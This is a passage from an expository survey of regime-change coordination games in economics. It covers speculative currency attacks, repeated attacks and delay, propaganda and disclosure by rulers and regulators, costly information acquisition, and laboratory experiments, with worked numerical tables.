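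Lukyanov and Yosifov prove this for a case in which the defender can cancel out 80 percent of speculators, values the currency's survival at 1 and pays 0.71 to act, and speculators need a 91.9 percent chance of success to attack. This case has exactly three equilibria in which all speculators share a cutoff signal.

| Equilibrium | Undefended currency falls at strengths up to | Defender acts on signals between |
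|---|---|---|
| Most cautious speculators | 0.004 | −0.49 and −0.13 |
| Intermediate | 0.044 | −0.24 and −0.16 |
| Boldest speculators | 0.081 | Never acts |

The last threshold is almost exactly 1 − c. The proof uses a computer to bound every rounding error and shows that three equilibria also exist for nearby values of the parameters. If the defence cost were above about 0.93, the defender would never act and there would be only one equilibrium.

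The example needs unusual numbers, since speculators must be nearly certain of success before they attack. Without a defence, the three thresholds differ by less than 0.08. The equilibria differ more in what happens to currencies with a strength below 0, which would fall without any attack. The defender saves some of them in the first two equilibria and none in the third. By contrast, the equilibrium stays unique in the model where a large speculator joins the attack. Lukyanov and Yosifov cite a model by Jann and Schottmüller (2021) in which a defender secretly chooses how much to invest in resistance, and the equilibrium is unique if there are enough potential attackers.

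| What is added to private signals | Does it change c? | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| A public signal, as in Metz | No | One if β ≥ α²/(2π) |
| An asset price, as in Angeletos and Werning | No | Several if private errors are small, unless the asset's payout has other risks |
| An interest rate, as in Tsyvinski and colleagues | Yes | Several, except in special cases |
| An interest rate, as in Tarashev | Yes | One, even where the test for a public signal fails |
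| A costly policy, as in Angeletos and colleagues | Usually, but it need not | Many |
| A hidden defender, as in Lukyanov and Yosifov | No | One or three, depending on the cost of defence |

Beliefs can also determine the outcome when there is no uncertainty about the regime. Lukyanov and Yosifov describe a model by Mitkov (2025) in which everybody knows the payoffs, but each person sees a private sunspot, a signal unrelated to payoffs. These signals determine a single probability that people will coordinate, without any change in the outside option, c or the strength of the regime.

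## Repeated attacks and the option to wait

A speculator who fails to break a fixed exchange rate today can try again next month. By then, everyone knows that the currency held. This knowledge works like a public signal, except that what people can infer from it depends on the size of the attack. Surviving a large attack shows that a regime is stronger than surviving a small one would.

Angeletos and colleagues built their 2007 model on this idea. The strength θ never changes, and people can attack in every period until the status quo falls. Each period has the same payoffs as the one-period game, with zero for staying out. Nobody sees how many others attacked. People start with a shared belief about θ, and each person receives a new private signal about it every period. They can average all their signals so far, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The typical error of that average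 is enough to describe how much they know. The signals are accurate enough that any one period, played alone, would have a single equilibrium.

### What survival reveals

The first period works like a game with only one chance to attack. The status quo falls if its strength θ is at or below some threshold above 0. If it is still standing in the second period, everyone knows that θ is above that threshold, and everyone knows that the others know it. The round-by-round argument for a single equilibrium started from the possibility that the regime might collapse by itself. Nobody can now believe that, so the argument no longer works from below. A person who expects nobody else to attack is sure that an attack would fail, so there is always an equilibrium with no attack after the first period.

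Whether there are others depends on two conditions. Let θ_last be the highest strength at which an earlier attack would have succeeded. A new attack with cutoff signal x* and threshold θ* must meet the same critical-mass condition as before, with σ now the typical error of the averaged signals. The indifference condition becomes

Pr(θ ≤ θ* | x*, θ > θ_last) = c

because the marginal agent now leaves out every strength that earlier attacks have ruled out.

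Every equilibrium in which people use cutoffs can be built one period at a time, starting from the first threshold. In each later period, if there is no solution above θ_last, nobody attacks and θ_last stays the same. If there is one, people may either attack at that threshold or not attack, and each choice leads to a different equilibrium.

There are usually two solutions or none. If θ* is barely above θ_last, the regime would fall at very few of its remaining possible strengths, so the marginal agent has little chance of success. If θ* is close to 1, the marginal agent's signal is so high that the regime looks unbeatable. The chance of success is highest in between, and an attack is possible only if that highest chance reaches c.

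### Quiet phases and dangerous ones

Suppose c is 0.4 and people initially believe that θ is about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If private errors are 0.10 in the first period, the first attack has a threshold of 0.12. The table shows what can happen after the regime survives that attack.

| Private errors | Threshold if this were the only chance to attack | Marginal agent's best chance of success | Possible thresholds for a second attack |
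|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 33% | None |
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 36% | None |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.25 or 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 55% | 0.15 or 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 74% | 0.13 or 0.58 |

Without new information, a second attack is impossible. People who did not attack the first time have no reason to attack now, and those who did have learned that the regime is stronger than they hoped. As people receive more private signals, they rely less on their starting belief that the regime is strong, which had held them back, and its survival also affects their beliefs less. A second attack becomes possible when the errors in private signals fall to about 0.08, and it is large from the start. Nobody attacks when errors are slightly larger, but at 0.08 about two-thirds of the population can attack a regime of strength 0.2.

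Angeletos and colleagues call the periods in which nobody can attack phases of tranquility, and those in which an attack may or may not happen phases of distress. A failed attack in a phase of distress can start a new phase of tranquility. If people attack when their errors are 0.05 and the threshold is 0.51, and the regime survives, their errors have to fall to about 0.025 before they can attack again. That takes about a dozen periods if each period brings a signal as accurate as the first one. A bolder attack that fails leads to a longer phase of tranquility, so an attack in one period discourages attacks in later periods, although people within one period encourage each other to attack.

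The number of possible attacks depends on people's initial beliefs about θ. With very precise signals, the marginal agent's chance of success is at most about 1 − θ*, so a new threshold can be no higher than about 0.6. If the regime has survived an attack with a threshold above 0.6, very precise signals therefore rule out another. This happens if people initially expect θ to be 0.5 instead of 0.7. The first attack then has a threshold of 0.90, and in the only equilibrium nobody attacks again. The dividing line in this example is an initial expected θ of about 0.61. Above it, there are infinitely many equilibria, with any number of attacks, provided that signals keep improving without limit.

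A regime with a strength above 0.6 then survives in all of these equilibria, though speculators may attack it many times. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that economic conditions can predict whether a currency falls but not when or how often speculators attack it. Their conclusion is clearest for strong regimes. A regime with a strength of 0.4 falls if an attack with a threshold of 0.58 takes place but survives if speculators never attack again, so its strength alone does not determine whether it falls.

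The third column of the table also shows how hard it is to prevent a second attack by raising the cost of attacking, c. With private errors of 0.05, a central bank has to raise c above 0.55. With errors of 0.02 it has to raise c above 0.74, and this threshold approaches 0.88 as the errors vanish. Some defences may therefore postpone a crisis without preventing it. The calculation leaves out anything that speculators might infer from the increase itself.

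### News, shocks and small groups

The pattern also holds in several variations of the model. If public news about θ arrives every period, there are always several equilibria, whatever people believed at the start, because bad enough news makes an attack possible but it is still possible that nobody attacks. If people get some information about the size of the last attack, a large failed attack can reveal that the regime is weak, and another may follow immediately.

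Shocks to the regime's strength matter more when nobody can observe them. A regime that survived last year may then be weak today, so a few people with very low signals may attack whatever the others do. If private signals become accurate enough while the size of the shocks stays fixed, there is a single equilibrium again. If the shocks are small, there can be one equilibrium when little new private information has arrived, several when there is more, and one again when there is a great deal. In an earlier model by Morris and Shin, everyone observes the regime's strength at the end of each period, so people learn nothing new from its survival and each period is a separate game with one equilibrium.

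The size of the population matters too. In a large population, people learn nothing from a period without an attack if they expected none. In *Coordination and Social Learning*, Huang (2018) instead has two new people arrive each period and see what all their predecessors did. A weak regime falls to one attacker, a medium regime falls to two, and a strong regime never falls. Once a lone attack has failed, everyone knows the regime is not weak. In every equilibrium, there is then a positive probability that people stop attacking for good, even if the regime is medium.

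This happens however strong a single signal can be. Once the shared belief that the regime is medium is very low, only an extraordinary signal can convince someone that it is medium. A person who gets one knows that the other person probably did not get one and will stay at home. When Huang lets people collect private signals over time, they can also become confident about what the other has learned. There is then an equilibrium in which a medium regime almost surely falls.

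### Why not attacking can stay at zero

The 2007 model sets the payoff of not attacking to zero in every period, even though people who stay out can attack later. Let V be the value of all later periods to someone who is still in the game.

| | Status quo falls | Status quo holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − c | −c + V |
| Do not attack | 0 | V |

A person has V after a failed attack whether or not they took part, so V cancels out of the payoff difference between attacking and not attacking, and its size doesn't affect the choice.

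This works because an attacker can attack again next period on the same terms, and because one person is too small to affect the regime or be noticed by others. Many real decisions violate at least one of these conditions. Money that goes into a factory is no longer available for a better project next year, a fund that loses heavily may have to close, and a failed rebel may be in prison. Not acting then preserves the ability to act later. The value of that ability depends on what people will do later, so the payoff from not acting is determined in equilibrium.

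### Waiting to see what others do

Dasgupta (2001), in *Coordination, Learning, and Delay*, studies an irreversible investment that people can make early, late or not at all. An early investor gets 1 − c if the project succeeds and −c if it fails. A late investor gets k less from a success because the money was invested for a shorter time. Never investing pays zero. People who wait see, with slight noise, how many others invested early.

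Suppose this view is almost perfect. Waiting then pays 1 − k − c if the project is going to succeed and zero otherwise, because the person stays out. Someone who puts the chance of success at p expects p − c from investing now and p(1 − k − c) from waiting, which are equal at p = c/(c + k). With c at 0.4 and k at 0.3, an early investor needs a 57 percent chance of success, up from 40 percent without the option to wait. At that point, the early investor's real outside option is waiting, which is worth 0.17.

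One might expect fewer projects to succeed, since people are more reluctant to go first. In fact more do, because those who hold back can still join. With very small errors in private signals, 43 percent of people invest early when the project is exactly at the threshold. Of the remaining 57 percent, 43 percent invest late, which adds another 24 percentage points. The project therefore succeeds if it needs up to 67 percent of people, compared with 60 percent if everyone has to decide at the start. In general, the threshold is

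θ* = 1 − c²/((c + k)(1 − k))

| Cost of delay k | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Almost 0.6 | 0.60 |

If delay costs almost nothing, nearly everybody waits and faces the original problem in the second period. If it costs nearly the whole gain, nobody invests late. An intermediate cost is best because it splits people into two groups, but they must be free to choose their group. If an organiser makes half of them decide early and half late, the threshold is only 0.51.

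Dasgupta suggests that a government raising money for a risky project could sell its bonds in two rounds and publish the result of the first. The second round must offer worse terms than the first, but not much worse. This advice depends on investors being well informed. When their private information contains large errors, early investors make many mistakes, and people may be better off if the penalty for waiting is very small, so that most of them wait and learn.

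A longer horizon can help coordination even more. Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart (2007), in *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning*, consider two people who can each invest once in any of many rounds, while their private information keeps improving. The project succeeds if it is sound and both have invested by the end. Suppose success pays 4 and failure costs 6, so each needs at least a 60 percent chance of success to invest. If they had to act simultaneously, neither would invest unless the project was good enough to succeed with only one investor, because the marginal investor thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not. With enough rounds, they almost always both invest in any sound project.

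The difference is that neither investor has to be sure what the other believes right now. If each round of delay reduces payoffs by a tenth, waiting can pay at most 3.6, so anyone more than 96 percent sure of success invests immediately. If the project is sound, each investor can expect the other to become that confident eventually, and this is enough reason to invest today. The result holds only if the deadline is distant and the project can wait for its second investor, so it would not help speculators whose sales have to arrive together.

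#### Options to leave and options to delay

The option to wait does not always help. In *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, Kováč and Steiner (2008) study projects with an early and a late stage, and compare an option to delay with an option to exit after the first stage. The effect depends on how the stages are connected.

| How the stages are connected | Option to exit | Option to delay |
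|---|---|---|
| Early profits depend on late participation | More failures | Fewer failures |
| Late profits depend on early participation | Fewer failures | More failures |
| Neither | No effect | No effect |

The proof extends the uniform belief to two stages. A marginal agent who can leave has a complicated belief about the second stage, because she will stay only if the news is good. Kováč and Steiner show that she can value that stage as if she had no exit option and considered every share of late participants equally likely. This explains the table. When people can leave, early participation is at least as high as late participation, so late profits that depend on early participation are higher than they would be without the option, and early profits that depend on late participation are lower. Dasgupta's project belongs in the first row, because the extra k that early investors earn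 depends on how many people join by the end.

In a small group, waiting can also signal what a player intends to do. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) argue in *Coordination via Delay* that a player who waits when they could immediately take the safer action signals an intention to take the more rewarding one later.

### When a failure costs later chances

*Coordination Cycles* (Steiner, 2005) studies a series of projects in which investing in one can exclude a person from later ones. In the simplest version, each person can invest only once, and new people replace those who have invested. A project with return r pays r − 1 plus the share of people who invest. If there were only one project, people would invest when r was above ½. With later projects to come, they invest only when r is above ½ + δV, where V is now the value of entering the next round and δ is the weight people give to it.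 The outside option is therefore worth δV, so people are more cautious about investing when future prospects are better.

Suppose returns average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and δ is 0.8. In the last round there is nothing to wait for, so the cutoff is 0.5 and practically everyone invests and earns about 0.6. In the round before, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the cutoff is 0.98 and nobody invests. One round earlier, the last round is further away, so waiting is worth less and the cutoff is 0.88. The cutoff keeps falling in earlier rounds, to 0.81, then 0.75, until it reaches about 0.60 in the ninth round from the end. Investment is quite likely again in that round, which raises the cutoff in the round before it to 0.74.

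Investment therefore comes in bursts even though returns hardly change. The older theory of self-fulfilling crises also had such swings but could not predict when they would occur, whereas this game has a single equilibrium. That uniqueness depends on everyone knowing which round is last. Without a last round, Steiner cannot identify a single path, although the cutoffs must still fluctuate if payoffs are like those in the example.

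The same reasoning applies to currency attacks if failed speculators may go bankrupt. Suppose that c is 0.4, half of the speculators in a failed attack go bankrupt, and the discounted value of staying in business is 0.4. A failed attack then costs 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while a successful one still gains 0.6, so speculators need a 50 percent chance of success. With very accurate signals, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A fee on attacks would have a similar effect, but this cost comes from the profits that speculators expect from later attacks, and it disappears if they expect none.

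### Revolts that end the game

A regime facing a revolt may also look ahead. Luo (2025), in *Reputation and Risk in Regimes*, studies a ruler who faces a new generation of citizens in each period and loses everything if a revolt succeeds. Joining a successful revolt pays 1, staying at home pays 0, and joining a failed one brings a punishment that the ruler chooses. Each generation acts only once, so it gives up no later chance by revolting now, and its outside option is zero. The equilibrium determines how severe the punishment is.

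With a punishment of 1, citizens revolt only if they see at least a 50 percent chance of success, and with very accurate signals regimes fall at strengths up to 0.5. With a punishment of 3, they need a 75 percent chance, and the threshold drops to 0.25. But punishing people lowers the ruler's payoff and can't change the outcome, because the revolt has already failed. If the game ended there, the ruler would punish nobody, and citizens would know it.

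A ruler who expects more revolts may punish to gain a reputation. Luo lets citizens suspect that the ruler might be a type who always punishes, and finds that this suspicion alone rules out almost nothing. Private signals alone do not help much either. When the ruler's strategy cannot depend on past events, everybody revolts, the ruler never punishes, and the regime falls almost immediately. With both the suspicion and accurate private signals, there is only one equilibrium in pure strategies (those without random choices), and in it the ruler always punishes. A ruler who cares more about the future does best with harsher punishments, because there is more to lose.

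The regime's strength is drawn afresh in each period, unlike in the model of Angeletos and colleagues, so when the regime survives a revolt, citizens learn about the ruler's readiness to punish but not about whether the next revolt can succeed. Revolts continue because the regime is sometimes weak, and the ruler has to punish repeatedly. Luo contrasts this with a 2017 model by Huang in which the regime's strength is permanent and the ruler gives up some payoff to fight off an attack while it is happening. In that model, a reputation for defending the regime stops attacks altogether, so the ruler never has to fight one off.

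## Propaganda, disclosure and costly information

A ruler can try to prevent a revolt by making the regime look stronger than it is, and a bank supervisor can publish a test result to stop a run. Both measures work mainly by changing what people expect one another to do, so they can succeed even when everyone understands the motive.

### Propaganda that citizens expect

In Edmond's model, a ruler knows the regime's strength θ and can secretly exaggerate it at a cost. Each citizen sees only the sum of θ, the exaggeration and a private error. Citizens know the ruler's costs and motives but not θ, so they can't tell how much of their signal is exaggeration. A ruler who survives gets θ minus the share of citizens who revolt, and rulers bear the cost of the propaganda whether or not they survive.

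The table applies Edmond's equations to the running example, with c = 0.4, if an exaggeration of 0.1 costs the ruler 0.1.

| Private errors | Regime falls if θ is below | Rulers who exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | Those between 0.46 and 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | Those between 0.30 and 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | Those between 0.18 and 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | Those between 0.05 and 0.09 |

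When citizens' signals have errors of 0.10, every ruler with a strength between 0.30 and 0.55 exaggerates just enough to centre those signals on 0.55. Citizens revolt on signals below 0.38, so only about 5 percent of them do. Without propaganda, 90 percent would revolt against a regime with a strength of 0.5. Citizens can't subtract a fixed amount to correct for the exaggeration, because weaker rulers exaggerate more. Even a citizen who guessed the true strength would gain nothing by revolting, because only about 5 percent of the others would join. Edmond shows that a single large opponent with very precise information would work out the exaggeration and overthrow every regime with a strength below 1.

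Precise signals help the ruler because they lie close together, so a small exaggeration moves most of them above the cutoff. As the errors in the signals shrink to zero, every regime with a strength above 0 survives. Propaganda can hurt the ruler when signals are very imprecise. If each extra bit of exaggeration costs more than the last, the threshold rises towards 1 as the signals become less precise, and rulers would be better off if they could credibly promise to tell the truth.

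Adding sources has a different effect from making them more precise if the ruler has to influence each source separately. In Edmond's example, the threshold depends only on the size of citizens' errors multiplied by the cost of exaggerating. Suppose citizens with errors of 0.10 start to follow four equally accurate sources instead of one, which halves their errors. The threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.18 if exaggerating costs the same, stays at 0.30 if it costs twice as much, and rises to 0.46 if it costs four times as much. Edmond uses this result to contrast radio in Nazi Germany, which the regime controlled and subsidised, with social media, which is harder to control.

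Edmond's model has only one equilibrium, whereas the policy traps model of Angeletos and colleagues has many. Citizens in the policy traps model see the policy separately from their signal of the regime's strength, while Edmond's citizens see only the sum of the two. Some of Edmond's computed examples add news sources that the ruler can't influence, or an opposition that pushes signals the other way. The ruler can still benefit from propaganda in both cases, although the opposition raises the threshold.

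Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study the contest between a ruler and an opposition leader under a very different assumption, that citizens take their signals at face value. Some citizens are partisans who always revolt, and neither leader knows how many there are when choosing how much to spend on propaganda. If 10 percent are partisans and there is no propaganda, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.60 to 0.64. When both sides can use propaganda, a ruler on the brink of collapse spends nothing, because persuasion no longer has any benefit, while the opposition still spends. In Edmond's model, by contrast, the weakest surviving ruler exaggerates most. Assuming that citizens take signals at face value probably overstates how effective both sides' messages are.

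### Passing a test

A government can also tell the truth about a regime but leave out the details. *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) models a policymaker who promises in advance to abandon the regime if its strength is below some level. If the regime is still standing, people know it is at least that strong, and they are less likely to attack. Published stress tests, in which a supervisor checks whether a bank could survive a shock, work similarly.

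The pass mark is difficult to choose. Suppose the policymaker passes every regime with a strength above 0. Then there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, as in the model of repeated attacks. But in the running example with errors of 0.10, there is also an equilibrium in which all regimes with strengths up to 0.60 fall, just as they would without a test. A policymaker who can't choose which equilibrium occurs has to plan for the worse one and set a mark high enough to eliminate it.

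| Private errors | Threshold without a test | Lowest pass mark that prevents every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With errors of 0.10, the test saves regimes with strengths between 0.43 and 0.60, while weaker ones fall. With errors of 0.01, it saves almost none, because people already know so much that they learn little from a pass. These figures assume that people consider every strength equally likely beforehand.

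*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies which public announcement is best if people always respond in the way that is worst for the policymaker. The best announcement should lead everybody to take the same action without giving them all the same beliefs. For example, some of a bank's investors stay because they think it is strong, others stay because they expect the first group to stay, and no investor should be able to tell which reason applies to the rest.

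A pass-fail announcement is best if a higher signal always makes a person relatively more optimistic, whatever the policymaker announces. Without this condition, extra detail can change who is most optimistic, and the policymaker can use that to save more banks. A pass-fail test need not use a single cutoff. A policymaker who values every rescue about equally may do better by failing some banks and passing weaker ones, which makes it harder for investors to work out together how strong a passing bank is. I expect such a test to be hard to defend in public, since a failed bank could point to a weaker one that passed.

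These tests also require the policymaker to keep a promise to report the results truthfully. Once a bank with a strength of 0.35 has failed a test with a pass mark of 0.43, the policymaker would prefer to announce that it passed.

### Asking one group at a time

Basak and Zhou avoid the problem of setting a high mark by dividing people into groups that decide one after another. Before deciding, each group learns from a public report whether the regime could still survive if nobody else attacked. A regime that could not survive would fall anyway, so lying about it would gain nothing.

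In the numerical example, c is 0.3 and private errors are at most 0.5. Without a report, regimes with strengths up to 0.70 fall. With two groups there are five equilibria, in which the strongest regime that falls has strength 0, 0.04, 0.35, 0.46 or 0.66. With five groups there is only one equilibrium in which people use cutoffs, and in it nobody attacks a regime that has passed the latest report.

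The proof starts with the last group. If the regime is still standing, it only has to withstand one more fifth of the population. Even the marginal agent in that group thinks the regime will survive with a probability above 70 percent, whatever the earlier groups did, so nobody in the last group attacks. People in the fourth group can work this out, so they too need to consider only their own group, and the same argument applies back to the first. In the model of repeated attacks, news of survival did not rule out another attack because the whole population could join it.

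More accurate private signals make the regime's task harder, and it needs 45 groups if the errors are at most 0.05 instead of 0.5. People must also be unable to choose when they act, and they must trust that the reports will continue. Telling them everything would not work as well, because if they knew θ and saw every earlier decision, everyone attacking would remain an equilibrium at any strength below 1.

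In Basak and Zhou's application to short-term loans, each due date that passes without a default shows publicly that the borrower has survived, so spreading the dates widely enough prevents panic-based runs. The lenders' outside option is not fixed here, since a lender who refuses to renew may recover only part of the loan. The result still holds because lenders always prefer to renew when survival is likely enough, even if it is not certain. However, the borrower has to choose the dates before knowing its own strength, because spreading them only when in trouble would reveal the trouble.

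### Different messages and unspoken ones

Private messages can prevent attacks on more regimes than public ones. Suppose that c is 0.4, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.1, and people have no information of their own. A public test then needs a pass mark of about 0.93 to rule out an attack, because people must be at least 60 percent sure that the regime would survive even if everyone attacked. A designer who can tell different people different things can protect every regime with θ above about 0.11.

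This second figure follows from a result by Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) for games with a potential, the sum used to rank equilibria in the water-plant example. In the best design, everyone takes the same action, and they take the designer's preferred action in the largest set of cases over which it has the highest average potential. Here, the average strength of the protected regimes must be at least 1 − c, counting any strength above 1 as 1.

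*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2022) gives an example of such messages. The designer tells some people the regime's true strength and tells the others a slightly higher number. A person who hears 0.5 knows that others may have heard a little more, and that they in turn may suspect others have heard more still. The doubt spreads down from regimes too strong to attack, much as it does with private errors. The design depends on the designer controlling everything people learn, and on people not comparing their messages.

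A policymaker may not have to say anything. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies people who see one another's past choices but can change their own only at random moments. The policymaker stays silent as long as enough people take the preferred action, such as leaving money in a bank. If too many start to withdraw it, the policymaker releases news that is very likely to make people slightly more confident and has a small chance of making them much less confident. For instance, if people think there is a 60 percent chance that the bank is sound, the news might raise this to 61 percent nine times out of ten and lower it to 51 percent otherwise.

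Repeated releases of this kind would bring people close to a belief at which staying is best whatever others do. Since everyone expects this, nobody leaves, and the policymaker never has to release the news. If people did start to leave, the policymaker would be willing to carry out the plan. The result holds only if staying is the dominant action in at least one possible state and the policymaker can produce news with exactly these odds.

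### When people have similar information

Many accounts of the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank say that depositors all read the same messages on Twitter. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that whether such similar information makes runs larger depends on what "similar" means. In the paper's example, two depositors each get good, middling or bad news, and running pays 0 whatever happens. Their news can become more correlated in a way that makes a depositor with middling news expect the other to have good news. That depositor then has less reason to run, so the largest possible run becomes smaller.

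One proposed measure of the similarity of people's information is based on how likely each person thinks it is that another has seen exactly the same thing. When similarity rises by this measure, more equilibria become possible in games where people want to do what others do. The largest possible bank run grows and the smallest shrinks, so the effect on a bank depends on which equilibrium its depositors are in.

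The effect is different again if those who stay out share the benefits of success. In *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024), two people each decide whether to work on a project. The project is certain to be completed if both work, and is completed with probability q if only one does. Completing a good project gives each of them 1, whether or not they worked. Suppose working costs 0.5, and a person who knows the project is good thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other knows it too. More similar information raises this chance to 80 percent.

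| Chance that one worker is enough (q) | Gain from working, less similar information | Gain from working, more similar information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Suppose two workers have similar information about a job. If one worker is rarely enough to finish it, the similar information makes both willing to work. If one is usually enough, each expects the other to do the job and prefers to stay out. In the general model, similar information can increase participation against strong regimes and reduce it against weak ones. The paper concludes that strong authoritarian governments gain most from restricting the press, which makes people's information less similar, while weaker ones may face larger protests if they restrict it.

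### Paying for information

So far people have received their information for free. How much they would pay for more depends on how it could change their choice. In the running example, a person who is just indifferent has a 40 percent chance of gaining 6 by acting, and so would pay up to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to learn the outcome before choosing. The payoff of staying out is not in this calculation because the person can have it with or without the information. Adding 100 to all three payoffs would leave the value of the information at 2.4. Doubling them would raise it to 4.8, although c would stay at 0.4.

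If the outside option is not fixed, the payoff difference between joining and staying at home changes, and so does the value of information. A citizen who gets 10 from staying at home after a successful revolution gains only 2 by joining. At the same 40 percent chance of success, information is worth at most 0.8 to that citizen.

Liao and Szkup (2025), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, study people who get one free signal and can then buy another. With errors of 0.1 in both signals, a second signal is worth about 1.2 to the marginal agent in the running example, but less than 0.01 to someone whose first signal was 0.8. Only people whose first signals are in the middle buy a second. It improves their choices, but the threshold stays at 1 − c, whatever the second signal's price and accuracy.

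To see why, suppose a person raises all their cutoffs, for buying information and for acting, by the same tiny amount, and so acts in a few more cases. The chance that a person acts falls from 1 to 0 as θ rises. If a share A of people act when θ is at the threshold θ*, a part 1 − A of this fall happens below the threshold, where attempts succeed. The extra attempts therefore succeed with probability 1 − A. If the original plan was the best one, they must break even, so 1 − A = c. At the threshold, the share who act equals the share needed, so A = θ* and therefore θ* = 1 − c.

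de Martí and Milán (2018), in *Regime Change in Large Information Networks*, find the same thing when people share signals with their neighbours in a large, sparse network. Better-connected populations have larger successful attacks and smaller failed ones, but the chance of success is the same. Both results assume that people start with no shared information about θ. If there is a public signal, the network matters. More connections then make success less likely if the cost of a failed attack is low, and more likely if it is high.

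#### When one person's learning encourages another's

Szkup and Trevino (2015) studied people who choose once, before seeing any private signal, how much to learn. If they have no shared information about θ, others' choices don't matter to them, because the threshold is 1 − c however much the others learn. With shared information, each person can have more reason to learn when the others learn more. In the example of repeated attacks, where everyone initially believed that θ was about 0.7, private errors of 0.10 gave a threshold of 0.12 for the first attack. Such an attack is almost certain to fail, so learning the outcome is worth only about 0.01. If the others have errors of 0.05, the threshold is 0.51 and learning the outcome is worth about 1.0.

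The effect can also be slightly negative. If people believe that θ is about 0.64, learning the outcome is worth 2.4 when the others' errors are about 0.02 and 2.3 when those errors are almost zero.

Whether there is a single threshold depends on what kind of information people can buy. Suppose that for a small price they can buy a test that tells them without error whether θ is above or below any line they choose. If everyone puts the line at 0.8, they all act when θ is at most 0.8, and nobody acts when it is higher. The status quo then falls exactly when people act, so nobody wants to move their line. The same is true of any other line between 0 and 1, so there are again many equilibria, even though everybody's information is private.

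If every test is slightly blurred near its line, the chance that a person acts falls smoothly as the regime gets stronger, instead of jumping. The argument about raising all cutoffs then applies, and only the threshold of 1 − c remains. Ming Yang studied such purchases of information in 2015, and later with Stephen Morris. It seems unlikely that anyone in a real crisis could reliably tell a regime that is just strong enough from one that is just too weak, which favours the single threshold.

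#### Who should learn more

Even if learning leaves the threshold unchanged, a planner who wanted a joint project to succeed could raise the threshold by choosing who learns. Liao and Szkup's planner would give a second signal only to people who would stay out after their first, since more information can change these people's decision only by persuading them to join. With two signals as accurate as before, the project would then succeed if it needed up to 72 percent of people to join, compared with 60 percent when people choose for themselves whether to learn. If the planner could provide any number of signals, nearly every project that the whole population could complete would go ahead. When people choose for themselves, too many optimists and too few pessimists buy information, and the planner can correct this only by observing their private signals.

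## Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix the outside option by announcing a sum of money and paying it whatever the other players do. The experimenter can then change the sum to see how people respond.

### A safe payoff and a prize

Several experiments use a game from *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002), in which 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15. Each student chose between a safe payoff and a prize worth a random number of points between 10 and 90. Those who chose the prize received it if there were enough of them, and otherwise got nothing. A larger prize needed fewer students, just as a weaker currency is easier to break and falls further. In most sessions, a prize of 50 needed eight of the 15 students and a prize of 20 needed all of them. The instructions did not mention currencies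 or attacks. Each student made 160 of these choices, and average earnings were about 14 to 22 euros.

Choosing the prize corresponds to acting, and the safe payoff to the outside option. Since a failed attempt paid nothing, the relative cost c was the safe payoff divided by the prize. The safe payoff was 20 points in one half of each session and 50 in the other. Students saw the exact prize in 13 sessions, and in the other 12 each saw only a private signal of it with an error of up to 10.

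If everyone knows the prize and the safe payoff is 20, everyone acting and no one acting are both equilibria for any prize between 20 and 76. The uniform belief, which treats every number of other students acting as equally likely, selects a single cutoff of 44 in this range. At a prize of 44, nine students must act to succeed. The chance that at least eight of the 14 others act is 7 in 15, so acting pays 20.5 on average, just above the safe payoff. At a prize of 43, ten students must act, and acting pays only 17.2 on average.

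The table gives the smallest prize at which people act, so a lower number means bolder people and more attacks.

| | Safe payoff 20 | Safe payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising equilibrium: act on any prize above the safe payoff | 20 | 50 |
| Uniform belief | 44 | 64 |
| Exact equilibrium with private signals | 42 | 66 |
| Best choice if each of the others tosses a coin | 48 | 56 |
| Best choice if each of the others acts with probability 2/3 | 40 | 52 |
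| Average student, prize known to all | 38 | 53 |
| Average student, private signals | 42 | 57 |

In 92 percent of cases, a student's ten choices in a round fitted a single sensible cutoff, even though the situations came in random order. With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the average cutoff matched the theory almost exactly. In the other three treatments, students were 6 to 11 points bolder than the theory predicts. They were still more cautious than the payoff-maximising equilibrium implies, especially when the safe payoff was 20.

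The two rules in the middle of the table need much less reasoning than an equilibrium, because a person makes one guess about how often others act and does not consider what the others are guessing. A guess of 2/3 fits the sessions with a known prize very well, but Heinemann and colleagues chose that number because it fit best, and they acknowledge that this is not a fair test.

Raising the safe payoff from 20 to 50 raised the average cutoff by about 15 points, whether or not students knew the prize. The uniform belief predicts a larger rise of 20, and the payoff-maximising equilibrium predicts 30. The rise itself is weak evidence for either prediction, because nobody should act for a prize smaller than the safe payoff, so any sensible rule predicts some rise.

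Changing the number of people needed for success is a better test, because it does not affect the payoff-maximising equilibrium. In four sessions, success required about 40 percent fewer people. With a safe payoff of 20, this change lowers the predicted uniform-belief cutoff from 44 to 33, and when students knew the prize, their average cutoff fell from 38 to 26. With a safe payoff of 50, the predicted fall was only 4 points, and the average hardly changed. Students therefore responded to the difficulty of coordinating, much as the theory predicts, although only two of these four sessions had a known prize.

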